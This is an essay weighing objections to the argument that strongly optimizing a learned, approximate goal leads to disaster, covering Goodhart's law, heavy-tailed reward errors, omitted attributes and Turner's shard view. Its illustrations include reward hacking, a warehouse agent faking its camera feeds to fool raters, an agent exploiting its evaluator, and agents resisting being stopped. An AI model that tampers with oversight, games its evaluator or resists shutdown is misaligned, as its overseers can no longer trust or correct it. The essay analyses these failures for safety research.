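# Objections to the argument that strong optimization breaks learned goals

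## The argument, its premises and the terms it uses

In AI safety research, an *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of some goal, and *optimization* is the search for whatever scores best by that goal. Developers of modern AI systems rarely write the goal down. They train a system on examples and ratings, and the goal it ends up with approximates what they wanted. If training went well, the approximation is accurate in situations like those in the examples. A long-standing argument holds that such a goal becomes dangerous when the agent optimizes strongly. The states of the world that score highest may be unlike anything in training, and may score high because of errors in the approximation. An agent that searches hard enough will find these states, and may do great harm by bringing them about.

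The worry is much older than machine learning. Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The wish fit his desire to be rich when he touched cups and chairs, but it applied to everything, so he also lost his food, his water and his daughter.

### The four premises

The argument needs four premises.

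1. The agent's goal is an approximation that training fitted to typical states.
2. In some atypical states the approximation has large errors.
3. The agent selects strongly enough to reach those states.
4. Nothing in the agent steers it away from them.

An *approximate goal*, or *proxy*, is a simplified or learned stand-in for what someone values, as a restaurant's star rating is for a good dinner. *Typical states* are situations like those the approximation was fitted to, and *atypical states* are situations unlike them. The star rating is useful to most diners on most evenings, but of little use to someone with a rare allergy. The errors in premise 2 also have to include terrible states that score too high, because these are the errors that cause harm. If a wonderful state scores too low, the agent merely misses it.

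Three replies, none of them directed at premise 1, have drawn much of the discussion. The first is that trained agents do not maximize a fixed objective, so the search in premise 3 never takes place. The second, against premise 2, is that the concepts networks learn extend sensibly to unfamiliar cases, and the large errors are missing or too rare to matter. The third, against premise 4, is that a capable agent would know that its goal is uncertain and would hold back.

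### A million plans

Suppose an agent can choose among a million plans. All but ten have a true value between 0 and 10, and the agent's score for each of these is within 0.5 of that value. The other ten each have a true value of −100 and a score of 50. The agent draws some number of plans at random, scores them and carries out the one with the highest score.

*Argmax* means choosing the highest-scoring of all available options. For example, a traveller uses argmax when they sort every flight by price and book the cheapest without checking anything else about it. *Selection strength* is the number of options that the agent, or its training, compares before keeping one. Selection is weak when an employer picks the best of three job applicants and strong when it picks the best of thirty thousand.

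Each draw has one chance in 100,000 of landing on one of the ten bad plans. With *n* independent draws, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. Any bad plan drawn beats every ordinary plan, because ordinary plans can't score above 10.5. The last column below assumes that the true values of ordinary plans are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and ignores the small errors in their scores.

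| Plans compared | Chance of meeting one of the ten | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | −0.5 |
| 100,000 | 63% | −59.5 |
| all, each once | 100% | −100 |

Searching raises the average at first. The average peaks at a little under 100 draws, and beyond roughly 4,650 the agent would do better to pick a plan at random. This is called *overoptimization*, which means pushing a score so far that the thing it was meant to measure gets worse. A teacher who drills students on past exam papers may raise both marks and learning for a month, then keep raising marks while learning declines. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the word slightly more broadly, to include the stage at which further optimization has merely stopped helping.

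Error also affects the choice among ordinary plans, but less severely. The top scorer out of a hundred is likely to be one whose small error raised its score. This is the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the best-scoring option to be overestimated, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated the lot. The curse does little harm here because the errors are at most 0.5 either way, so the chosen ordinary plan can be at most one point worse than the best ordinary plan drawn. The agent fails because of the ten bad plans, whose scores are wrong by 150.

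Ordinary testing would probably miss the ten plans. Someone who checks 10,000 random plans against their true values has about a 90% chance of seeing none of the ten, and would then reasonably report that the score is accurate to within half a point. That report would be true of every plan tested, but it would be a poor guide to what happens when an agent searches the whole million for high scores.

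How much search counts as "strong enough" depends on how common the errors are. If a thousand plans in a million were bad instead of ten, 1,000 draws would carry the same 63% risk that 100,000 carry here. So premises 2 and 3 cannot really be settled separately. Evidence that large errors are rare shows only that a weaker searcher is safe. A critic who finds one catastrophic error must still show that the agent would reach it.

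The example also assumes answers to some disputed questions. Real planners do not draw plans at random. One that climbs step by step towards higher scores might reach the ten bad plans far sooner than the table suggests, while one that relies on habit might never consider them. The bad plans are also suspiciously easy to spot. Their score of 50 is far above anything an ordinary plan can earn, so an agent that distrusted every score over 10.5 would be safe. If they scored 10.6, they would win just as reliably and be much harder to spot.

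### Where the argument comes from

The argument's best-known precursor is *Value is Fragile*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2009) claimed that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it was shaped by a goal system that inherited human morals reliably and in detail. In his main example, a mind that has nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might spend eternity replaying one highly optimized experience. Another mind might pursue the feelings of discovery and love without caring whether it had discovered anything or met anyone. Yudkowsky allowed that some values could be left out without such a loss, but he claimed that there was more than one whose omission alone would remove almost all of the future's worth.

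The essay mostly states its conclusion without proving it. Yudkowsky wrote that the full case rested on about three quarters of his earlier posts, which he did not try to summarize. His examples also concern goals that are missing a whole part, so they do not show why a goal that works nearly perfectly in ordinary life would fail at the extremes, which is what premises 1 to 3 are about.

Scott Garrabrant's work on Goodhart's law adds to that explanation. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Garrabrant divided such failures into four kinds, and his later paper with David Manheim refined the division. The most relevant kind here is *extremal Goodhart*, in which an approximate goal fails because the states that score highest on it differ in kind from those it was fitted to.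 For example, a lower price means a better deal until the price is so low that only a fraudulent shop would offer it.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, model insufficiency, the measure is a simplification that is roughly right in the region where people observed it. Someone fits a simple curve to the data because the more complicated terms are tiny there, and selection on that curve then moves towards a region where those terms are large. In the second, a change of regime, the relationship itself differs between regions. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, so the link between measured speed and damage changes just where the damage is greatest. A learned goal could fail in either way, though model insufficiency matches premises 1 to 3 more closely.

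The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* connects this work to Yudkowsky's claim. A slightly wrong goal may correlate with the true one within a restricted set of options. Extreme optimization searches much harder over a much larger set, where the correlation may fail. If it does, a top score on the wrong goal is no evidence of true value, and one should expect the winning state to be about as good as a random one. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the Red and Green Lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train a passenger takes. Further on, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

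Carlsmith says outright that this reasoning is not airtight and that it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks. The argument has another gap, because an outcome no better than a random one is a catastrophe only if random outcomes are worthless, as Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of matter would be. Among the million plans, a random pick is worth about 5, which is only mediocre. The example ends in disaster only because it also assumes that the highest-scoring plans are worth far less than average. Someone who applies the argument to a real system needs a reason to believe either that random outcomes would be worthless or that the highest-scoring options would be far worse than average.

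Two of the three replies come from Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk. Grace objects that leaving out boredom altogether is a different sort of mistake from the small inaccuracies of a system trained on plenty of data. She also argues that a system can reliably push towards an outcome without acting much like a maximizer.

### Understanding, motive and search

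People debating the argument often fail to distinguish what a system understands, what motivates it, and how hard it searches. An insurance salesman may understand perfectly which policy suits a customer, care only about his commission, and compare just the three policies on his desk. Sending him on a course about customers' needs would not change his motive. Giving him a catalogue of ten thousand policies could leave the customer much worse off, even though his motive stayed the same.

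Yudkowsky addressed the confusion between understanding and motive early on, in *Value is Fragile*. He imagines an objector who asks why a superintelligence with a worthless goal would not notice that the goal was wrong and rewrite it. He answers that a mind that lacks human values will not spontaneously develop them and use them to overrule its goal. Such a mind could still know exactly what people would say about its plans. In a later passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky gives a reason why training might produce this split between understanding and motive. Experience corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it does not correct in this way a goal that agrees with the training signal on every case tested and departs from it elsewhere.

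Premise 1 is about the goal that drives the agent's behavior, so the reply about learned concepts must be about that goal too. A language model that answers hard ethical questions well has shown that it *understands* something about human values. For the reply to succeed, the system must have that understanding, and the well-behaved concept must also be the one that governs what the system does.

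The reply about caution must meet a similar requirement. *Goal uncertainty* is an agent's own estimate of how likely its representation of the goal is to be wrong. For example, a cook who is unsure whether the guests eat fish may call them before going to the market. The cook calls only because they want the guests to enjoy the meal, whereas a cook who wanted only to prepare a fish course would have no reason to ask.

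Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has proposed terms for what motivates an agent, and the debate now relies on them. A *grader-optimizer* is an agent whose only or main aim is to get a high output from some evaluation of its plans. An example is a pupil who wants a high mark and would be as happy to get it by charming the examiner as by studying. Turner contrasts this with a *decision-influence*, or *shard*, which is a learned tendency to favour certain actions in certain contexts without scoring every possible outcome. An example is the habit of buying bread when passing the bakery, which doesn't involve ranking all possible outcomes by how much bread they contain. The main disagreement over premise 3 is whether trained networks contain decision-influences, and whether these stay harmless in a very capable agent.

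Search strength is also a separate matter, partly because the search can happen outside the agent. Developers often train a network, called a *reward model*, to predict human ratings, and then use it to score another model's outputs. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Over many rounds this can amount to strong selection, even if the finished model considers only one course of action each time it acts. Manheim and Garrabrant mention natural evolution as an example of this kind of cumulative selection, in which each generation starts from the survivors of the one before.

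A common result is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that the designers of the score did not intend. Call-centre staff whose bonus depends on short calls do it when they hang up on difficult customers. Van Roy also applies the term to Midas and his gold. Reward hacking can have different causes. One employee may have looked for a way to exploit the score and worked out that hanging up pays, while another drifted into the habit because the bonuses kept arriving.

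## Why maximizing an approximate goal can fail

An agent can maximize a slightly wrong goal and do almost no harm if the goal is only slightly wrong in every state the agent could reach. Katja Grace's point about small inaccuracies is correct for such goals, as a short proof shows. Defenders of the original argument therefore have to explain why a learned goal would be more than slightly wrong in some of those states.

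### Small errors everywhere

Suppose that no state's score differs from its true value by more than a fixed amount, ε. Let *b* be the state with the highest true value and *w* the state with the highest score. Three inequalities limit how much true value the agent can lose by choosing *w* instead of *b*.

1. The true value of *w* is at least its score minus ε.
2. The score of *w* is at least the score of *b*, because *w* has the highest score of all.
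3. The score of *b* is at least its true value minus ε.

Suppose an agent's estimate of each option's value is never off by more than ε. If *w* is the option it rates highest and *b* is the best option, then the true value of *w* is at least the true value of *b* minus 2ε. For example, if a hotel guide's ratings are never off by more than half a star, its top-rated hotel is at most one star worse than the best one. The bound holds however many hotels the guide lists and, more generally, however hard the agent searches.

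The proof requires the errors to be small in *every* state, including states nobody has seen. Among the million plans, the ordinary ones meet this condition with ε = 0.5, but the ten bad ones violate it by a wide margin.

Defenders of the argument accept the bound but deny that it covers the errors we should expect. Their main example is an agent that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it. A firm might train an agent to look after a warehouse, with staff rating its work from camera feeds and smoke alarms. On normal days the ratings are accurate. But if the agent replaces the feeds with a recording of a tidy warehouse, it gets top ratings even if the building burns down. The error in the ratings is then as large as the difference in value between a tidy warehouse and a burnt one.

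More ratings of the same sort would not remove this error. Staff who see only the feeds would rate the burning warehouse highly every time, so even a perfect prediction of their ratings would be unsafe to maximize. Defenders contrast this error with the ordinary differences between people's values, which Grace offers as evidence that small differences are tolerable. Almost everyone would object to the fake recording if they knew about it, so people's disagreements look much more like small errors spread across all cases.

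The case also assumes that the agent is able to tamper and that its goal follows the ratings instead of what the staff meant by them. Tampering must also score better than honest work, which is not guaranteed, because a tidy warehouse earns top marks too. It might score better because a recording would not show the occasional mishaps of a real warehouse, or because faking the feed takes less effort and the score rewards saving effort.

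### How much agreement would be enough?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simple model, developers can't exclude such errors by requiring the score to agree closely with true value before they let the agent act. The model has a continuous space of states, and both the score and the true value vary continuously between 0 and 1. The developers can guarantee that the two rarely differ by more than a small tolerance on randomly sampled states. However small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions, some score meets this guarantee but reaches its unique maximum at the state with the lowest true value.

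The construction of such a score starts with the true value function and adds a spike at the worst state, along with a few other adjustments. The spike is so thin that random samples almost never land on it, but the agent ends up there as its optimizing power grows without limit.

The simplest example has four states. Two trains approach a junction, and an agent sets two switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and at 0 if both turn, because the trains then crash. A score could match these values in three cases but rate the crash at 1, so an agent maximizing the score would choose the crash. With more switches, the number of possible settings grows exponentially, and a single wrongly scored setting becomes a tiny fraction of the total.

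The results are a little less worrying in a finite world where people regard many states as perfect. Cross and colleagues count a score as catastrophic only if every way of optimizing it leads to the worst outcome. Such a score must therefore undervalue all the perfect states and overvalue a terrible one. If 10,000 of a million states were perfect, the score would have to be wrong about at least 10,001 states.

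Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic scores exist, not how likely they are, and that the spike in their proof is not something training would naturally produce. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the scores that training might yield. One obvious choice would favour simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and one can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes by choosing a suitable language.

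So the theorem by itself gives little reason to expect disaster from a real system. The sensor case is more worrying because the error there has a cause, namely that the raters can't see the difference.

### When errors are random

Some errors in a learned goal have no particular cause and resemble noise. With errors like these, whether a hard search does damage depends largely on how often very large ones occur.

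In the mildest case, each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among 1,000 options, the highest score is about 4.6 on average. Half of that is error, so the winner's true value is about 2.3. This overestimate is called the optimizer's curse. The option with the highest true value is worth about 3.2 on average.

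Yet searching further still helps. The highest-scoring of ten options has a true value of about 1.1 on average, and the highest-scoring of a million about 3.4. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied this case by examining the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring options alone. With normally distributed errors, this correlation shrinks towards zero as the selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly.

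*Heavy-tailed* errors behave differently. Extreme values are far more common under a heavy-tailed distribution than under a bell curve, as with the sizes of cities or fortunes. Formally, the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential function of that value. Suppose that every error is at least 1 and that the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*³. These errors have a standard deviation of about 0.87, so they are slightly less spread out than the normal ones. The table compares the two cases.

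| Options kept, by score | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 in 6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Best 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Best 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

Gentle selection works equally well in both cases. With heavy-tailed errors, though, an enormous score almost certainly comes from one enormous error, and the option's true value is close to that of an option chosen at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use *strong Goodhart* to mean that score and true value are negatively correlated among the top scorers. They find it when the error, like the one here, follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Their rough rule for such errors is that if score and goal have a correlation of 0.99, it is unwise to keep less than the top 14% of options. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

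*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied the distinction to language models. Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the model to outputs on which the reward model is reliable. Developers measure the distance by *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of how much more probable each output has become.

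Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed. A model could produce ordinary outputs almost all of the time and, very rarely, an output with a huge error in its score. The larger the error, the more rarely the model needs to produce it to keep the same average reward. The penalty shrinks towards zero, because such outputs are not extremely improbable under a heavy-tailed distribution. A model can therefore have arbitrarily high reward and almost no penalty, but no more true value than the starting model. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets true value rise without limit.

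They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring sequences also found little to exploit. If 1% of a model's outputs were the best sequence they found, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, and the KL divergence would be large.

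This is mildly reassuring about those two reward models. Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also expect that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

### Errors that depend on true value

The reassuring half of their theorem also requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition. Other researchers had already found that optimizing hard against small reward models makes outputs worse, which should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the features that earn an output an undeserved high score also tend to make it bad.

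Kwa and colleagues give an example in which maximization fails only because the error depends on the true value. True value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The errors average zero at every level of true value, and none of them is heavy-tailed. But a score of 10 is much more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large positive error than from an option truly worth 10, so the very highest scorers are almost all mediocre. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of their average true value, although a direct calculation gives 1, because options near the top of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score. In either case the average levels off, so more search eventually stops helping.

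When the error depends on the true value, the result can also be far worse than mediocre. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a setting in which the error again has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value. Only the thickness of its tail varies, and the tail is thickest for the worst options. As selection on the score becomes stricter, the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, later relaxed the independence assumption and formally defined Goodhart effects of different strengths.

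These results bear on the gap in Carlsmith's version of the argument between an outcome no better than random and a terrible one. When errors are independent, even the hardest search does no worse on average than picking at random. In the table above, it does much better with normal errors and hardly any better with heavy-tailed ones. To show that the outcome would be disastrous, a defender of the argument has to claim either that random outcomes are themselves disastrous or that large errors are more likely in bad states. Sensor tampering is an example of the latter, since an agent has most to gain from a fake recording when the warehouse is in terrible condition.

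### Goals with something left out

A goal can also fail without any noise, because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people care about, each with a lowest possible level. More of any attribute is better, but increasing it uses up limited resources. The agent's goal includes only some of the attributes.

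The first theorem is that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal is at its lowest possible level there. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its goal and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

The paper's example is a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the goal. As the system maximizes this goal, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two attributes the designers choose.

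Bringing an attribute to its lowest level need not be a disaster, however, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for a condition under which it would be. Their condition, which the philosopher Sven Neth calls Compactness, concerns the states that are possible with the available resources and have a value of at least *u*, ignoring the attributes' lowest possible levels. For every *u*, the set of these states must be closed and bounded, so that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the resources or lowers the value below *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when omitting an attribute can cause an arbitrarily large loss of value, *provided that the attribute's lowest level is low enough*.

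In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. His example has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, both at least 0. The true value is *x* + *y*, and resources limit the world to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The agent's goal is *x* alone.

The best state the agent can reach with its resources has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total value of about 6.64. But the agent raises *x* as far as it can, which means reducing *y* to 0, and finishes with *x* and the total value both at about 4.25. If it started from (3, 3), where the total value is 6, this is a clear loss, although the agent might first do some good by using spare resources to raise *x* to about 3.58 without changing beauty (*y*). If it started from (2, 2), where the total value is 4, the total rises slightly.

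The condition holds in this example whichever state the agent starts from. It is too weak because it guarantees a loss only if beauty can fall far enough. It is also too strong, since it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit. Neth shows this by converting *x* + *y* into a value between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The agent makes the same mistake as before, but the condition no longer holds.

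He proposes two replacements.

- **Minimal Balance:** every affordable state with the highest possible true value has at least one unmentioned attribute above its lowest level. If this holds, an agent that maximizes the incomplete goal will miss the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned attribute is above its lowest level today, and every affordable state in which it is at its lowest would be worse than today. If this holds, the agent will eventually leave things worse than it found them.

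Minimal Balance holds from both starting points in the example, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). Minimal Balance requires only that the ideal world include something the goal leaves out. Defenders of the argument need Actual Balance to predict harm, and it is a claim about how good the world already is and how much of that depends on what the goal omits. Neth finds it plausible because the present world is at least somewhat balanced.

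Neth acknowledges that his results describe only the long run, so they don't show how soon the harm would begin. They also concern goals that omit something entirely, as Yudkowsky's examples do. Cross and colleagues also study goals that include everything but get the trade-offs wrong. They prove that if the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, some goal of this kind leads to the worst state on the frontier, which is the set of states where improving any attribute requires reducing another. In their example, a restaurant agent's goal includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely for more meals.

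In Neth's example, an agent that mistakenly counts happiness twice as heavily as beauty reaches a true value of about 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. It has to count happiness at least 19 times as heavily before it gives up beauty altogether. The numbers would differ with other resource limits, but here a moderate mistake in the weights lowers the true value only slightly, even under perfect maximization. The model gives much stronger support to the fear that an agent will sacrifice what its goal leaves out than to the claim that every weight must be exactly right.

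Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest avoiding this failure by repeatedly updating the goal to cover the attributes that currently matter most and least. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute to do this, and they used an incomplete goal because they couldn't. He prefers stopping the agent when outcomes start to get worse. That requires less information, but someone still has to notice the decline in time, and the agent has to let itself be stopped.

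### From possible to likely

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) try to show that we should expect general-purpose AI to fail. They begin with the standard result that the gap between a trained model's performance and the best possible performance on its objective is the sum of three parts. One arises because the network may be unable to represent the best solution, another because the training data are only a sample of the situations that matter, and the third because training stops before it finds the best available solution. None of the parts can be negative, so a model satisfies its objective perfectly only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice.

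This much is sound, but it shows only that some gap exists, and the 2ε bound shows that a gap can be harmless. To reach a stronger conclusion, Maier and colleagues add that developers can't write down exactly what they want. They also use the results about heavy tails, which they acknowledge hold only for particular families of distributions. They infer that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default" because a training objective leaves many aspects of human preferences unspecified, and errors could grow in any of them.

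Maier and colleagues also hold that nobody can know how the errors are distributed, because nobody can write down the true goal. If so, their claim that the errors probably have heavy tails is a judgement, just as a more hopeful claim would be, and the little direct evidence from reward models mildly suggests otherwise. Their final step, from strong Goodhart to humans losing control of AI, also assumes that capable agents will seek self-preservation and resources whatever their goals. Their recommendation to limit how strongly developers optimize such systems is better supported. If nobody can tell in advance where more optimization starts to do harm, it makes sense to leave a safety margin.

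Some people who are more hopeful about AI still accept the argument for the most extreme cases. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith grants that current training methods will probably not produce exactly the right values. He also grants that an agent will create a world with roughly no value to humans if it chooses its actions for their long-term results, has values that are not exactly right, and optimizes for them extremely hard. His one exception is an agent whose values give non-trivial weight to something that is exactly right.

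Carlsmith accepts this point for the sake of his discussion and does not offer a new proof of it, so his acceptance adds little support for the argument. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks developers can avoid building agents that pursue long-term goals in this way, and should aim for ones that follow instructions safely.

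## The view that trained agents do not maximize a fixed objective

Carlsmith's concession applies only to agents that optimize extremely hard for what they value. Alex Turner argues that nobody has to build such an agent and that training need not produce one. He disputes premise 3, that the agent selects strongly enough to reach the states where its approximate goal is badly wrong, but he does not claim that learned goals are accurate everywhere. He thinks an agent can pursue something effectively without looking for situations where its understanding of that thing fails.

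### Two schoolchildren

Turner introduced the idea in 2022 with a thought experiment. A boy has been misbehaving at school, and his mother can change what he cares about. Turner calls him "value-child" if she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and "evaluation-child" if she makes him care about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well.

At first both boys do their homework, so it makes no difference which she chose. But evaluation-child rates his plans with a mental model of his mother's judgement and picks the one with the highest rating. As he gets better at this, he finds that the model gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym teacher, on whom his mother has a crush, so he works a little less and spends a little more time around the gym. Much later, when he is far more intelligent than she is, he finds that a strange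 set of scribbles on a blackboard makes the model return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine, so he draws the scribbles. Value-child has no reason to draw them, because they get no work done.

Evaluation-child is a grader-optimizer. He exploits a calculation in his own head, without interfering with his mother or tampering with anything, unlike the warehouse agent that replaced its camera feeds. The evaluator doesn't have to exist. An agent that cared only about how highly Albert Einstein would have rated its plans would have the same problem.

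Using ratings does not by itself make someone a grader-optimizer. If a man thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is trying to have fun. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. He would then welcome anything that raised his ratings, including a flaw in his own judgement.

Turner also describes how value-child might make a decision one morning. His friends are talking about a video game before class. He predicts that if he stays with them he will daydream through mathematics, which conflicts with his concern for working hard. He looks for the cause of the problem and then for a remedy, and walks away to ask another boy about a homework problem. He has foreseen consequences and made a plan without ranking all the mornings he could have had.

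### Argmax and the optimizer's curse

Turner accepts that the original argument applies to agents that use argmax. The optimizer's curse grows with the number of plans compared, and an agent that considers *every* plan has to consider the one its evaluation overrates most. The number of plans is also enormous, since ten possible actions at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ plans.

Suppose an agent's designers want diamonds. They could have wise people think about each plan for 5,000 years and then score it, but some plan will contain a sequence of commands that impairs these people as they study it and makes them write down a huge number. The designers could use a formula that counts diamonds in the predicted future, but the winning plan might be one whose consequences the agent predicts wrongly. If they used a learned concept of a diamond, much like a person's, the winning plan might be to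 make some object that activates the concept more strongly than any real diamond does.

In the example of the million plans, an agent could protect itself by distrusting every score above 10.5. Turner doubts that such rules help in general, because a designer who could list every plan that deserves distrust would already have a correct evaluation of all plans. A statistical remedy that discounts high estimates according to the usual size of the errors has a similar weakness, because a wide enough search will find any plans for which its assumptions about the errors are wrong.

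Turner argues that the difficulty hardly depends on the goal, because an argmax agent would exploit an evaluation of "picked five flowers" as readily as an evaluation of human happiness. He concludes that the problem lies in the agent's design, whereas Yudkowsky attributed it mostly to the complexity of human values.

Turner limits this claim to tasks in which the agent must find a plan that its designers could not have specified themselves. Without this limit, the claim would have an obvious counterexample. A designer could give a score of 1 to chewing gum on a particular chair in a particular way and 0 to everything else, and argmax would select exactly that plan. Turner sees a chance of about 95% that developers will fail to train an evaluator that withstands an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. He gives no derivation for these personal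 estimates. He allows that a score safe to maximize might exist, as the 2ε bound implies, but he expects nobody to find it.

A weak search causes only a mild optimizer's curse. Turner imagines choosing among three research directions while grumpy about one of them. He might pass over the best of the three, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him.

### The candy example

If an agent doesn't maximize what it values, its values must affect its actions in some other way. According to Turner, they do so through a large collection of decision-influences. An agent's *policy* is a function π: C → A, where C is the set of contexts and A is the set of actions. A context includes the agent's current thoughts as well as what it sees, and an action can be a decision about what to think next. A value is part of the mechanism that computes this function.

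His example is a person who values candy. The value might include these rules:

- If candy is in the centre of your field of vision, grab it.
- If you are hungry, your blood sugar is low and your current plan could lead to candy, make getting candy a subgoal.
- If you hear the word "candy" and your hunger is above 20, salivate.

A real person would have a few thousand such rules, formed by tens of thousands of rewarding experiences. These rules are more than reflexes, because the rule about subgoals uses the person's general ability to plan, which might eventually lead someone with this value to run a candy factory.

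Turner then damages the value by deleting the rule about salivating, making some rules stronger and others weaker, changing "candy" to "sweets" in one of them, and lowering a hunger threshold to 14. The person still values candy and gets it. Other changes would matter more. If the concept of a flower replaced the concept of candy in every rule, the person would eat flowers when hungry. If the rules rarely fired, the person would eat little candy, however strong the rules were.

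An argmax agent is much less tolerant of faults, because its search leads straight to them. The candy lover does not go looking for the missing rule about salivating. Turner makes a similar point about two students, one who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning. The first practises exam tricks, and the second forgets a quiz because of a good physics book, but both do well at school.

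The example is convincing about familiar situations, because the person's rules formed in a world of shops and kitchens and the person is still in that world after Turner's change. It gives little information about a world in which most of the remaining rules misfire. Turner acknowledges in a note that an influence learned in one context may fail to activate in another where its designers would want it to.

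### "Maximize this value" as a type error

Turner thinks "maximize my candy value" is a type error, like asking a program for the square root of a word. The value is an influence on decisions, which need not assign numbers to possible futures or even rank them, so argmax has nothing to maximize.

One could maximize something related, such as the firing rate of the neurons through which the candy influence acts. This would probably produce a bizarre stimulus with no candy in it, even though the person cares about candy. Turner concedes that his complaint is partly pedantic, since people who talk of maximizing their values usually mean doing as well as possible by what they care about.

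Turner concludes that an agent's values direct its search and that the agent does not search against them. Value-child cared about his work, which gave him a problem to solve that morning, and he solved it by planning. He never looked for the plan that would trigger that concern most strongly. Turner adds that an agent able to reflect would deliberately avoid plans likely to fool it, but this claim is about caution and bears on premise 4.

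Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the distinction holds up in a working program. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with an empty plan and generates five possible changes. It predicts the consequences of each, has the diamond influence rate them, and adopts a change that raises the rating. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary optimizer with an evaluator inside, which is what Turner had warned against.

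Turner answered that the source of the proposed changes matters as much as the ratings. An agent that earned its past rewards by getting diamonds has learned to think of ways to get diamonds. If it earned them by making an evaluator produce high numbers, it has learned to think about the evaluator, including how to trick it. Similarly, an animal welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans, regardless of how each would rate a given plan. But Turner admitted that he had no general definition separating the two kinds of agent.

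Shah's objection weakens the charge of a type error, because the diamond program does contain a number that can go up. The program would rate up to 1,000 changes in 200 rounds and up to 5,000 in 1,000 rounds. If those 5,000 changes were random draws from the million plans, the agent would do worse than picking a plan at random, since that happens after roughly 4,650 draws. Turner's case therefore depends on the empirical claim that training produces agents whose proposals are not random.

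### Pseudo-agents

Grace gives reasons to expect real systems to resemble the agents Turner describes, and reasons people might want to buy such systems. She defines utility maximization as always doing what scores best by one fixed measure of outcomes, given one's beliefs. No physical system can do this, because the computation is intractable. She calls systems that push towards a goal without maximizing anything *pseudo-agents*. Everything that has goals, including people, is therefore at best a pseudo-agent.

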